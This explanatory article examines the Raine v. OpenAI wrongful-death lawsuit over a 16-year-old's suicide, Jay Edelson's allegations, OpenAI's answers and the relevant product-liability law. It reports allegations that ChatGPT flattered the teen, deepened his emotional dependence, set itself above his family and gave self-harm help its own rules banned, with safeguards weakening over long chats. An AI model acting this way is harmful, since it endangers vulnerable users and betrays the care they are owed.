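# Jay Edelson's Case Against OpenAI in Raine v. OpenAI

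## Jay Edelson, the Raine family and the lawsuit

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a California lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and caused their son's death. OpenAI denies this. It told the court that a full reading of Adam's chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). As of early December 2026, no court had decided which side is right.

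The family's most visible lawyer is Jay Edelson, who has spent about two decades suing technology companies.

### Edelson and his firm

Edelson founded Edelson PC, a Chicago plaintiffs' firm, which mostly represents people who bring lawsuits rather than the companies they sue. Such firms usually work on contingency, taking a share of what the client recovers and earning no fee if the client loses. Edelson PC's web page for its AI practice offers free consultations but gives no fee terms. In a January 2026 interview with Lawdragon, a legal publication, Edelson said he understood why other firms avoid cases in unsettled areas of law, where nobody knows what a claim is worth or what a court will do, but that this uncertainty attracted him.

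His best-known win is a $650 million settlement with Facebook. The company had collected templates of users' faces to suggest whom to tag in photos, which the plaintiffs said broke an Illinois law on biometric data. Edelson PC's *Curriculum Vitae* for its founder says the firm co-led the case. Before the settlement, when Edelson was 42, a New York Times profile had already described him as the "boogeyman" of technology executives. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reposted the profile as *Jay Edelson, The Class-Action Lawyer Who May Be Tech's Least Friended Man*.

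Edelson's way of working is clearer in a less famous set of cases. His firm sued the makers of "social casino" apps, online gambling games on which some players lost their savings. At first it lost badly, as judges considered the games harmless and saw no damages. Edelson told Lawdragon that the firm then told more of the players' personal stories and gave the court an iPad loaded with the apps so that the judge could try them. He put the recoveries at close to a billion dollars, while his firm's CV for him lists over $675 million.

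The largest AI settlement associated with Edelson is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay to settle a copyright class action. His firm, Edelson PC, writes on its AI page that "we secured" the settlement. But his CV lists him as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel", a lawyer for the publishers' interests within a wider group, and he calls himself one of the chief negotiators. Andrew Zaleski wrote in an April 2026 profile for The Information that Edelson had "shared in" the settlement, which seems the fairer description.

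The firm also employs its own computer forensic investigators. Edelson traces this to a big case over how Microsoft had coded its phones, which he lost because the company understood the technology far better than his side did. The team now tests chatbots' safety measures, reverse-engineers AI systems and pitches ideas for new suits. The firm credits the team with finding a change in OpenAI's safety rules that became central to the firm's argument in the Raine case. Edelson denies being against technology, and his lawyers use an AI tool that the firm built for itself.

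In a profile of Edelson by Fortune (2019), the Vanderbilt law professor Brian Fitzpatrick warned of conflicts of interest when private firms work for state attorneys general, who may be influenced by campaign contributions. Edelson's firm does such work, and it had made several $10,000 political donations in Illinois, including one to the attorney general then in office. Edelson answered that the firm backs politicians who care about the same issues. Fitzpatrick thought forced arbitration, which keeps consumers out of court, was the greater harm. Edelson has political and commercial interests of his own, though they don't bear on whether the Raines are right.

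### From homework help to the courthouse

The parties are fighting about what caused Adam's death. The order of events is less contentious.

Adam, the third of four children, lived in Orange County, California. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history. That autumn a long-standing health problem flared up, and he moved to an online programme to finish his school year at home. By the end of November he was telling the chatbot that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. In January 2025 he bought a subscription. His version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

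These details come mostly from Kashmir Hill's New York Times story, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*. OpenAI has acknowledged that the conversations took place. Hill reported that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff on Slack that Adam had talked with ChatGPT in the days before he died, and that safeguards "did not work as intended" in some of its responses.

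Adam died on Friday 11 April 2025. His parents had not known that he was suicidal. About a week later, they got into his phone. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) recalled that they were looking for bullying in Adam's texts or trouble on social media, and that they had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Then they found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide.

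Hill reported that the parents first reacted differently. Matthew told his wife, "Adam was best friends with ChatGPT." Maria, a social worker and therapist, read the conversations and concluded, "ChatGPT killed my son." The lawsuit now has to prove essentially what she concluded, but Hill wrote that nobody can know for certain why Adam took his life. She listed other strains on him, including his isolation while studying at home. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told her that the cause of such deaths is "rarely one thing."

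The Raines had set up a foundation in their son's name, at first to help other bereaved families with funeral costs. After reading the chats, they shifted its focus to warning parents about chatbots. A friend suggested a lawsuit and introduced them to Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group that had already helped to sue another chatbot company. Jain's group and Edelson's firm took the case together. Edelson says the case "came to us", unlike the suits his investigators propose.

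On 26 August 2025 the two groups of lawyers filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, as No. CGC-25-628528. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). On 22 October the Raines replaced their complaint with a longer one, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which has the same defendants and the same seven claims but adds allegations about OpenAI's safety rules. It lists only Edelson PC's lawyers, omitting the Tech Justice Law Project's without explanation. The case is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431), a coordinated proceeding that puts similar California suits before one San Francisco judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes it by number.

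*Raine* was, as Edelson PC advertises, the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, but it was not the first against a chatbot company. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service offers role-playing chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, made the same point the day after the Raines filed. Jain, who worked on both cases, told CBS that *Raine* was to her knowledge the second wrongful death suit over a chatbot in the United States, and her group, the Tech Justice Law Project, reproduces the remark in *TJLP in the News*. By the time the Raines sued in August 2025, a federal judge had already refused to dismiss Garcia's case. *Raine* was new because it targeted OpenAI and ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant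 that, by OpenAI's count, 700 million people used each week.

### The defendants and the seven claims

The Raines sued three OpenAI entities. The original filing, *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), describes OpenAI, Inc. as the nonprofit parent, OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the business that builds ChatGPT and sells subscriptions, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC as the owner of the underlying technology. The Raines also sued Altman, alleging that he personally brought forward the launch of GPT-4o and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The remaining defendants are ten "John Doe" employees and ten "John Doe" investors, whom the Raines accuse of helping to rush the release and promise to name once they identify them. They had named none by the October version. They ask the court to hold all the defendants jointly and severally liable, which would let the Raines collect an entire award from any one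 defendant.

Edelson told Lawdragon that the way to win is "to keep the cases simple", and that at its core this is a product liability case. Four of the seven claims are themselves product liability claims.

1. Strict product liability for a design defect. Strict product liability is liability for harm from a defective product, without proof that its maker was careless. A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, so that every copy has it.
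2. Strict product liability for failure to warn. The maker sold the product without telling users of risks that it knew or should have known.
3. Negligence in design. Negligence is harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take, so here the Raines do have to prove carelessness.
4. Negligence in failing to warn. The test is again what a reasonable company would have done, this time about warnings to users and their parents.
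5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. One of the laws that the Raines accuse OpenAI of breaking is the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide.
6. Wrongful death. Close relatives sue for their own losses from a death that they say the defendant caused.
7. A survival action, which lets the family pursue claims that the dead person could have brought had he lived.

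The wrongful death claim and the survival action are easy to confuse, but they differ in who is compensated and for what. Wrongful death is the parents' own claim, for the loss of Adam's love and companionship, funeral costs and the support he might have given them later in life. In the survival action, they sue in Adam's place. That action includes the product liability, negligence and unfair competition claims, and through it they seek damages for what he suffered before he died and punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

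The unfair competition claim covers the three companies but not Altman. It would bring the Raines almost no money, since they ask for the return of Adam's subscription fees. Its value to them is the injunction, a court order that would change how ChatGPT works. They want age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, notice to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also ask OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors that were obtained without proper safeguards, which could cost the company far more than refunding a few months' subscription.

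### Allegation, evidence and finding

A complaint is a plaintiff's account of what happened and why the law should provide a remedy, and its claims are untested when it is filed. The Raines plead only their own acts and experiences from personal knowledge. They plead everything else, including every statement about decisions inside OpenAI, "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for things that a party believes but did not witness.

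Evidence is what the parties give the court to support or rebut those statements, such as chat logs, internal emails and testimony under oath. Much of it emerges only in discovery, when each side can force the other to hand over documents. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after weighing the evidence. A ruling that lets a case go forward, like the one in Garcia's suit, is not a finding of fact, because at that stage the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

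Press statements carry less weight than any of these. On the day of filing, in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Edelson promised to show a jury that Adam would be alive if not for "intentional and reckless decisions" by OpenAI and Altman. This is advocacy, and it forecasts what he hopes to prove. Besides informing the public, the statement may also be meant to put pressure on OpenAI, which would plausibly raise the price of a settlement. Edelson told Lawdragon that a jury verdict in a case like this would have "huge impacts on OpenAI", and that his firm takes that exposure into account when it values the case.

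The wording of the claim about GPT-4o's safety testing has varied. In the complaint, the lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week, "according to reports". Matthew Raine told the Senate that public reporting "confirms" this. Edelson told Lawdragon that OpenAI did "weeks of testing instead of months". His version differs from the one week alleged in the complaint, and repeating either allegation adds no evidence for it.

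OpenAI's public statements deserve the same treatment. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the day it answered the Raines in court, OpenAI promises to start with the facts and make its case respectfully, but it too is a party trying to win the case. The most important evidence, Adam's chat history, is still mostly not public. The Raines declined to give the Times the full transcript, and PolitiFact worked from portions that the family provided. OpenAI bases its denial on the full history.

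## What Edelson says OpenAI did wrong in designing and releasing ChatGPT

On the day the Raines sued, Edelson said that OpenAI and Altman "prioritized market share over safety". The quote comes from a press release by his co-counsel, the Tech Justice Law Project. The complaints expand it into a chain of causes:

1. OpenAI hurried GPT-4o's release to beat Google, and cut safety testing to do it.
2. GPT-4o had features that made users emotionally dependent on it.
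3. OpenAI's written instructions weakened the model's response to suicidal users.
4. OpenAI's software flagged Adam's messages, and the company did nothing.

The Raines could win without proving that OpenAI rushed the release, since a product can be defective no matter how long its maker tested it. The evidence for the four allegations varies a lot.

### The race with Google

In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, Edelson's firm alleges that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024 and that Altman moved the date up when he learned of Google's plans. The dates fit this account, since OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google presented new Gemini models. The complaint also alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model cause harm.

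Edelson's firm has decent evidence of a rushed process. It quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and the company's preparedness team calling the testing "squeezed". But the firm names no witness and cites no document for its claim that Altman overruled anyone.

It is also unclear how the rush would have led to Adam's death. The preparedness team tests for catastrophic risks, and with another month it still might not have simulated a depressed teenager who talks to the model for hours. The test results in OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, which both complaints cite, are more relevant. The Raines infer from the report that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o by asking it single harmful questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions that way, but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds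 of conversation. If the inference is right, OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test, and more time before launch would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI then had eleven months before Adam died to run tests with several rounds, which looks worse for it than the launch date does.

The press release also promised evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to releasing GPT-4o and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, "quit over it". The complaints allege that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of top safety researchers, and they list Sutskever first because he resigned the next day. But they give no evidence of his reasons beyond the timing. He may have left for other reasons, since he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, and his farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Jan Leike, who resigned the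 same week, is a stronger example for Edelson because he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike led research on controlling far more capable future systems, and his criticism was not about how GPT-4o treated suicidal users.

### Features that fostered dependence

The amended complaint blames four features of GPT-4o for Adam's attachment to it. Memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, saved personal details from his chats and used them in later ones. Humanlike language, such as "I understand", suggested that somebody cared. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, led ChatGPT to affirm even his darkest thoughts. ChatGPT also often ended its replies with an offer to keep talking.

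The Raines support this with figures on Adam's use of ChatGPT. He spent under an hour a day on it in December 2024 and about 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, often past two in the morning. He and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day. But the figures don't establish why he used it so much. Adam was studying at home, and he might have turned to the chatbot more because he was getting worse. The chats are stronger evidence. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend.

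The Raines quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI wrote it in late April 2025 about an update that it released and withdrew after Adam's death, not about the version Adam used. The admission does show that GPT-4o could become sycophantic and that OpenAI's checks could miss it.

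The complaints also allege that OpenAI built these features to maximize the time users spent, but they cite no internal document in which OpenAI set that goal. OpenAI denies this motive. Its post *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day of the suit, says, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. Internal emails and product metrics, if Edelson obtains them in discovery, would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

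OpenAI's post lists responding "with empathy" among its safeguards, but Edelson told the Guardian in late August 2025 that GPT-4o was too empathetic, because it had leaned into Adam's suicidal thoughts and supported them.

### The written instructions

In their original complaint, the Raines already alleged that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and never ask users to clarify their intent. ChatGPT therefore could not find out whether a request was really about suicide.

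The amended complaint of 22 October 2025 also alleges that ChatGPT once had a rule against discussing suicide at all, that OpenAI removed it five days before launching GPT-4o, and that OpenAI weakened its rules again two months before Adam died. Edelson's firm relies on three documents: guidelines from July 2022; OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first version of its published guide to how its models should behave; and the revision that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February.

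| Document | Requests for self-harm content or help | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines, as reproduced in the amended complaint | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", for example with "I can't answer that" | No separate instruction in the passage reproduced |
| May 2024 Model Spec (OpenAI) | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Help users "feel heard and understood" and offer crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
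| February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI) | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Create a "supportive, empathetic, and understanding environment"; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 guidelines are not in doubt, and Fortune (2023) described them long before the lawsuit. But the Raines read them too broadly when they allege that ChatGPT had to "categorically refuse any discussion of suicide". The quoted passage from the guidelines covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A user who writes that he feels hopeless isn't asking for such content. OpenAI also dates the change differently. It says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. That would put the change more than a year before GPT-4o, though this is the company's own account.

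OpenAI kept the ban on helping with self-harm in both revisions of the Model Spec, and each version includes a sample refusal for a user who asks about suicide methods. In February 2025, as the Raines stress, OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of "disallowed content" and put it under "take extra care in risky situations". But OpenAI gave the ban "Platform" authority, the highest level, which users cannot override. The instruction to stay in the conversation has only "User" authority, so on paper the ban takes precedence if the two conflict, which resolves the "unresolvable contradiction" that the Raines allege.

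The dates don't fit the Raines' argument about "assume best intentions". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed the phrase among its defaults. But the ban on asking users about their intent appears in the February 2025 version, in a section on illicit behavior. Under that section, the model should assume good intentions only if "compliance is not disallowed for other reasons", and helping with self-harm is disallowed. The Raines blame the contradiction on the rushed launch of May 2024, which can't explain a sentence that OpenAI published nine months later. They also date the removal of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another.

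The documents mostly show OpenAI replacing a blunt refusal with a supportive reply, while keeping the ban on practical help. But OpenAI did give up part of a safeguard, because under the new instructions ChatGPT was supposed to stay in a conversation about suicide however long it went on. The best evidence for Edelson may be a detail that his firm's comparison leaves out. Both versions of the Model Spec label as wrong a sample reply in which the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line. According to the amended complaint, a group of clinicians recommended a very similar reply in September 2025, in which ChatGPT would say that it is not human, that it can't provide the support needed, and that the user should contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

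These documents also describe how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, which may differ from how they behaved. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, and in February 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" it. If the chat logs in the complaints are accurate, ChatGPT gave Adam help that both versions prohibited. That supports the claim that the product was defective more strongly than the claim that OpenAI's instructions caused the failure.

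### The flagged messages

OpenAI's moderation system is automated software that scores messages for content such as self-harm. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* and the amended version give the same figures for Adam's chats:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
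- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The last photograph that Adam uploaded, hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

The Raines allege that OpenAI never ended a conversation with their son, alerted them or directed him to a person who could help, although it automatically blocks requests for copyrighted text. ChatGPT did sometimes offer crisis resources, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, and OpenAI counted more than 100 such referrals in its formal answer of November 2025. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide is therefore hard to interpret, because it may include messages that gave the number of a suicide hotline.

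The source of the scores is unclear. Edelson's firm had them when it filed, before discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the firm's investigators may have run Adam's saved chats through it themselves. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems recorded at the time or whether anyone saw it. OpenAI's internal logs should make this clear.

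If the logs match, this is probably the strongest part of Edelson's account, because it concerns what OpenAI knew about one particular boy. The complaints allege that ChatGPT's memory also recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". The 0% score is a different kind of failure, because the software missed the danger completely and a rule that acted only on high scores would not have caught it.

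### From recklessness to intent

The amended complaint differs less from the original than the family's lawyers suggested when they presented it as a move from recklessness to intentional misconduct. The original complaint already blamed "deliberate design choices" and accused OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, and Edelson had used the word "intentional" on the day it was filed. The amended version adds a specific deliberate act, the removal of the refusal rule.

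This matters for punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff who wants them must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The Raines can therefore try to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, without having to prove that it wanted anyone to be hurt. A jury might see a rushed launch as carelessness, but it would find it harder to excuse a company that knowingly deleted a rule protecting suicidal users in order to keep them talking. However, if OpenAI changed its instructions because it thought a supportive reply would help such users more than a flat refusal, the same documents would be evidence that it made a judgment, possibly a bad one, about safety.

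Edelson focuses on Altman partly because, to win punitive damages from a company, a plaintiff generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. The Raines also allege that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

Apart from the launch, the evidence about what Altman knew comes mainly from his public remarks. Some of it is weak, because two of the remarks the Raines quote don't show what he knew while Adam was alive. The Raines quote him as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam died, while discussing whether such conversations should have the legal confidentiality of a therapist's office. The Raines also quote his September 2025 estimate that about 1,500 people a week may have talked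 about suicide with ChatGPT and still died, which he calculated by applying ChatGPT's share of the world's population to global suicide figures.

### OpenAI's changes and Edelson's replies

On the day of the suit, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was saddened by Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). In a blog post that day, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company added that GPT-5, released that month, had made progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance.

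Edelson's firm uses this concession in two ways. In one part of the amended complaint, the firm treats it as proof that OpenAI knew of a dangerous flaw and hid it. In another, the firm calls the explanation a "distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule and alleges that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. Both problems could be real, but a flaw that appears only in long chats fits badly with the claim that OpenAI's instructions caused the failure from the start.

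On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls. Edelson told reporters that these were vague promises, and that Altman should either declare ChatGPT safe or take it off the market at once. Released at the end of that month, the controls let parents link their account to a teenager's and restrict some features. In the amended complaint, the Raines call them "superficial and ineffective" because parents have to find them and switch them on, and because a Washington Post reporter got past them within minutes. They demand that minors have a parent's consent before using ChatGPT at all. They also allege that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This seems wrong, since OpenAI had announced alerts for when it detects that a teenager is in acute distress, though it's fair to question whether the alerts work well enough.

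OpenAI responded to the demand for age verification with age prediction, software that estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT and applies stricter settings if so. OpenAI announced it in September 2025 and began a wide rollout in January 2026. It falls short of the demand for mandatory verification of every user, but verifying everyone would require adults to give up more privacy.

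On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He promised a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o and, from December, erotica for verified adults. Eight days later, Edelson's firm called the post a "public victory lap" in the amended complaint and pointed out that minors could still use GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying few people still chose it. It did not attribute the decision to the lawsuits.

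In October 2025, the two sides disagreed most over ending conversations. The amended complaint describes every other reform as secondary to the refusal rule, which OpenAI had not restored. But a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment, and the clinicians Edelson's firm cites recommended a referral to human help rather than a refusal alone. The order the Raines request is narrower than their rhetoric. It would require ChatGPT to automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, which is easier to defend than a ban on discussing suicide at all.

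## Why Edelson says OpenAI is liable, and how OpenAI answers

Edelson's main claims rely on product liability law, which courts developed mostly for physical goods. He must show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect helped cause Adam's death. Even then, OpenAI could win if the First Amendment or federal internet law protects what a chatbot writes. Much of the guidance on these questions comes from trial judges in other cases, whose rulings don't bind the San Francisco court.

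### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

Strict product liability applies to products but not to services. Someone injured by a faulty ladder need only show that the ladder was defective, while someone harmed by an accountant's bad advice has to show that the accountant was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, the Raines lose their two strict liability claims and have to prove carelessness.

Judges have disagreed about how to classify software of this kind:

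| Ruling | Court | Product or service? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta*, March 2023 | California trial court | Facebook is "more akin to a service than a product" | Negligent design claim dismissed |
| California social media cases (JCCP 5255), October 2023 | California trial court | The platforms are not products | Strict liability claims dismissed, negligence claim allowed |
| Federal social media cases, November 2023 | Federal trial court in California | Depends on the feature | Product claims allowed for some features |
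| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025 | Federal trial court in Florida | A product, where the claim concerns the app's design | Strict liability and negligence claims allowed |

The JCCP 5255 ruling is probably the most awkward for Edelson, because it also came in a coordinated California proceeding about harm to young people. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict liability claims but let the plaintiffs try to prove negligence. *Jacobs* could damage his case more, because the judge there dismissed even a negligent design claim on the ground that Facebook was a service. OpenAI could make the same argument against the Raines' negligent design claim.

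In the federal social media cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each feature resembled a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. She found that parental controls did, because physical goods such as medicine bottles have childproof locks. Under this approach, the Raines' complaints about missing age checks and parental controls look like product claims, but their complaints about what ChatGPT told Adam are harder to classify that way.

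*Garcia* is the only one of the four about a chatbot. Lawyer Gary Rinkerman's slide deck, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), sets out Judge Anne Conway's reasoning. Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. One earlier court had refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product when a mother blamed it for her son's stabbing. But another had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app. Conway treated Character.AI like Lyft's app, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She was interpreting Florida law, though, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her ruling.

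OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Edelson's firm seems to have expected this, since its *First Amended Complaint* calls ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would decide the case. That seems too strong, since the Raines could still pursue negligence if the judge followed Kuhl rather than *Jacobs*. Neither article reports a ruling on the question. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

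### Was the design defective?

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff needs to meet only one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The California Supreme Court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). It made the second much easier for plaintiffs by requiring the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury.

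Edelson PC argues that GPT-4o fails both tests. Under the first, it says consumers don't expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him harm himself, or expect safety features to "degrade" in normal use. A jury might well agree, but California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that how a language model behaves over thousands of messages is a matter for experts. If that argument succeeded, jurors would apply the risk-benefit test. They would consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much more expensive or less useful it would have made the product.

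The firm's main example of a safer design is how ChatGPT handles copyrighted text. ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because the book is under copyright. The firm also cites a June 2025 hearing in a copyright case, where OpenAI explained that its models learn to withhold some answers they could give. The firm argues that if OpenAI can protect authors this way, it could have protected suicidal teenagers and chose not to.

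The contrast proves less than the firm claims, though it would work well on a jury. The firm alleges that ChatGPT will "refuse these requests and stop the conversation", but in the firm's own examples ChatGPT refuses without stopping the conversation. When it declined to draw a public figure for Adam, it invited him to ask for something else. OpenAI had also instructed GPT-4o to refuse help with self-harm, so the two subjects differed less in the instructions than in how reliably the model followed them.

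Suicidal intent is also harder to recognize than a request for a named book, because it may show only over weeks of conversation. The firm replies that OpenAI's moderation system detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy", but the firm gives no false-alarm rate. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, and each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent one harmless message a week, it would make 1.4 million false flags every week. Ending a conversation after one flag would therefore be a poor design. But Adam's account had 377 flags by the firm's count, and a rule that responded to a repeated pattern would make far fewer mistakes.

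A cutoff could also leave many suicidal people alone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. This objection is much weaker against refusing every request for suicide methods, because few people who need help would lose anything if ChatGPT withheld that information.

Edelson's best alternative design is probably a combination of reliable refusals on suicide methods, continued support on everything else, and a person who steps in after repeated warnings. In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer something like the last part. Its Trusted Contact feature lets adults name someone for OpenAI to notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The feature makes it harder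 to call the idea impractical, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have built it before Adam died.

If ChatGPT counts as a product, jurors may be able to treat later improvements to it as evidence of a defect. California generally bars plaintiffs from using such improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not cover strict liability.

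National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. If he is right, the Raines may also be unable to trace a harmful reply to a particular design choice. But they could still show that a separate filter would have caught the reply, and OpenAI would have the burden of defending a design it can't fully explain.

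The failure-to-warn claims depend less on engineering. The Raines say that if OpenAI had disclosed the risk of emotional dependence and the limits of its safeguards, they could have supervised or stopped Adam's use. Conway let Garcia's claim proceed on a similar allegation. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users accept that their use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and that they won't rely on it as their only source of truth. This is a limited warning, mainly about wrong answers. A parent who thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool would not learn from it that a child could become attached to a chatbot.

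### Did the design cause Adam's death?

The Raines have to show that the defect was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way, though it need not have been the only cause. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Edelson's promise to show that Adam would otherwise be alive is therefore close to what the law requires.

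Older cases are another obstacle for Edelson, because courts often treated suicide as a free and independent act that broke the chain of causation. A California appeals court softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It said that a careless defendant could be liable if the wrong produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but generally not if the person understood the act and could have resisted it. The court was stricter with defendants who intended to cause serious mental distress, who could be liable if their conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. Edelson's claim of intentional misconduct doesn't meet that standard on its own, because he alleges that OpenAI deliberately loosened a safety rule, not that it intended to distress Adam. His better argument is that the missing safeguards should have prevented suicide, so OpenAI can't call Adam's death an unforeseeable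 break in the chain of causation.

In its formal answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, as NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025) reported.

OpenAI answers in part that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he used it. The Raines' complaint supports this by quoting Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it harder to blame ChatGPT for starting his suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't rebut the claim that ChatGPT made them worse or helped him act on them. The law also generally holds defendants responsible for harm they cause to unusually vulnerable people.

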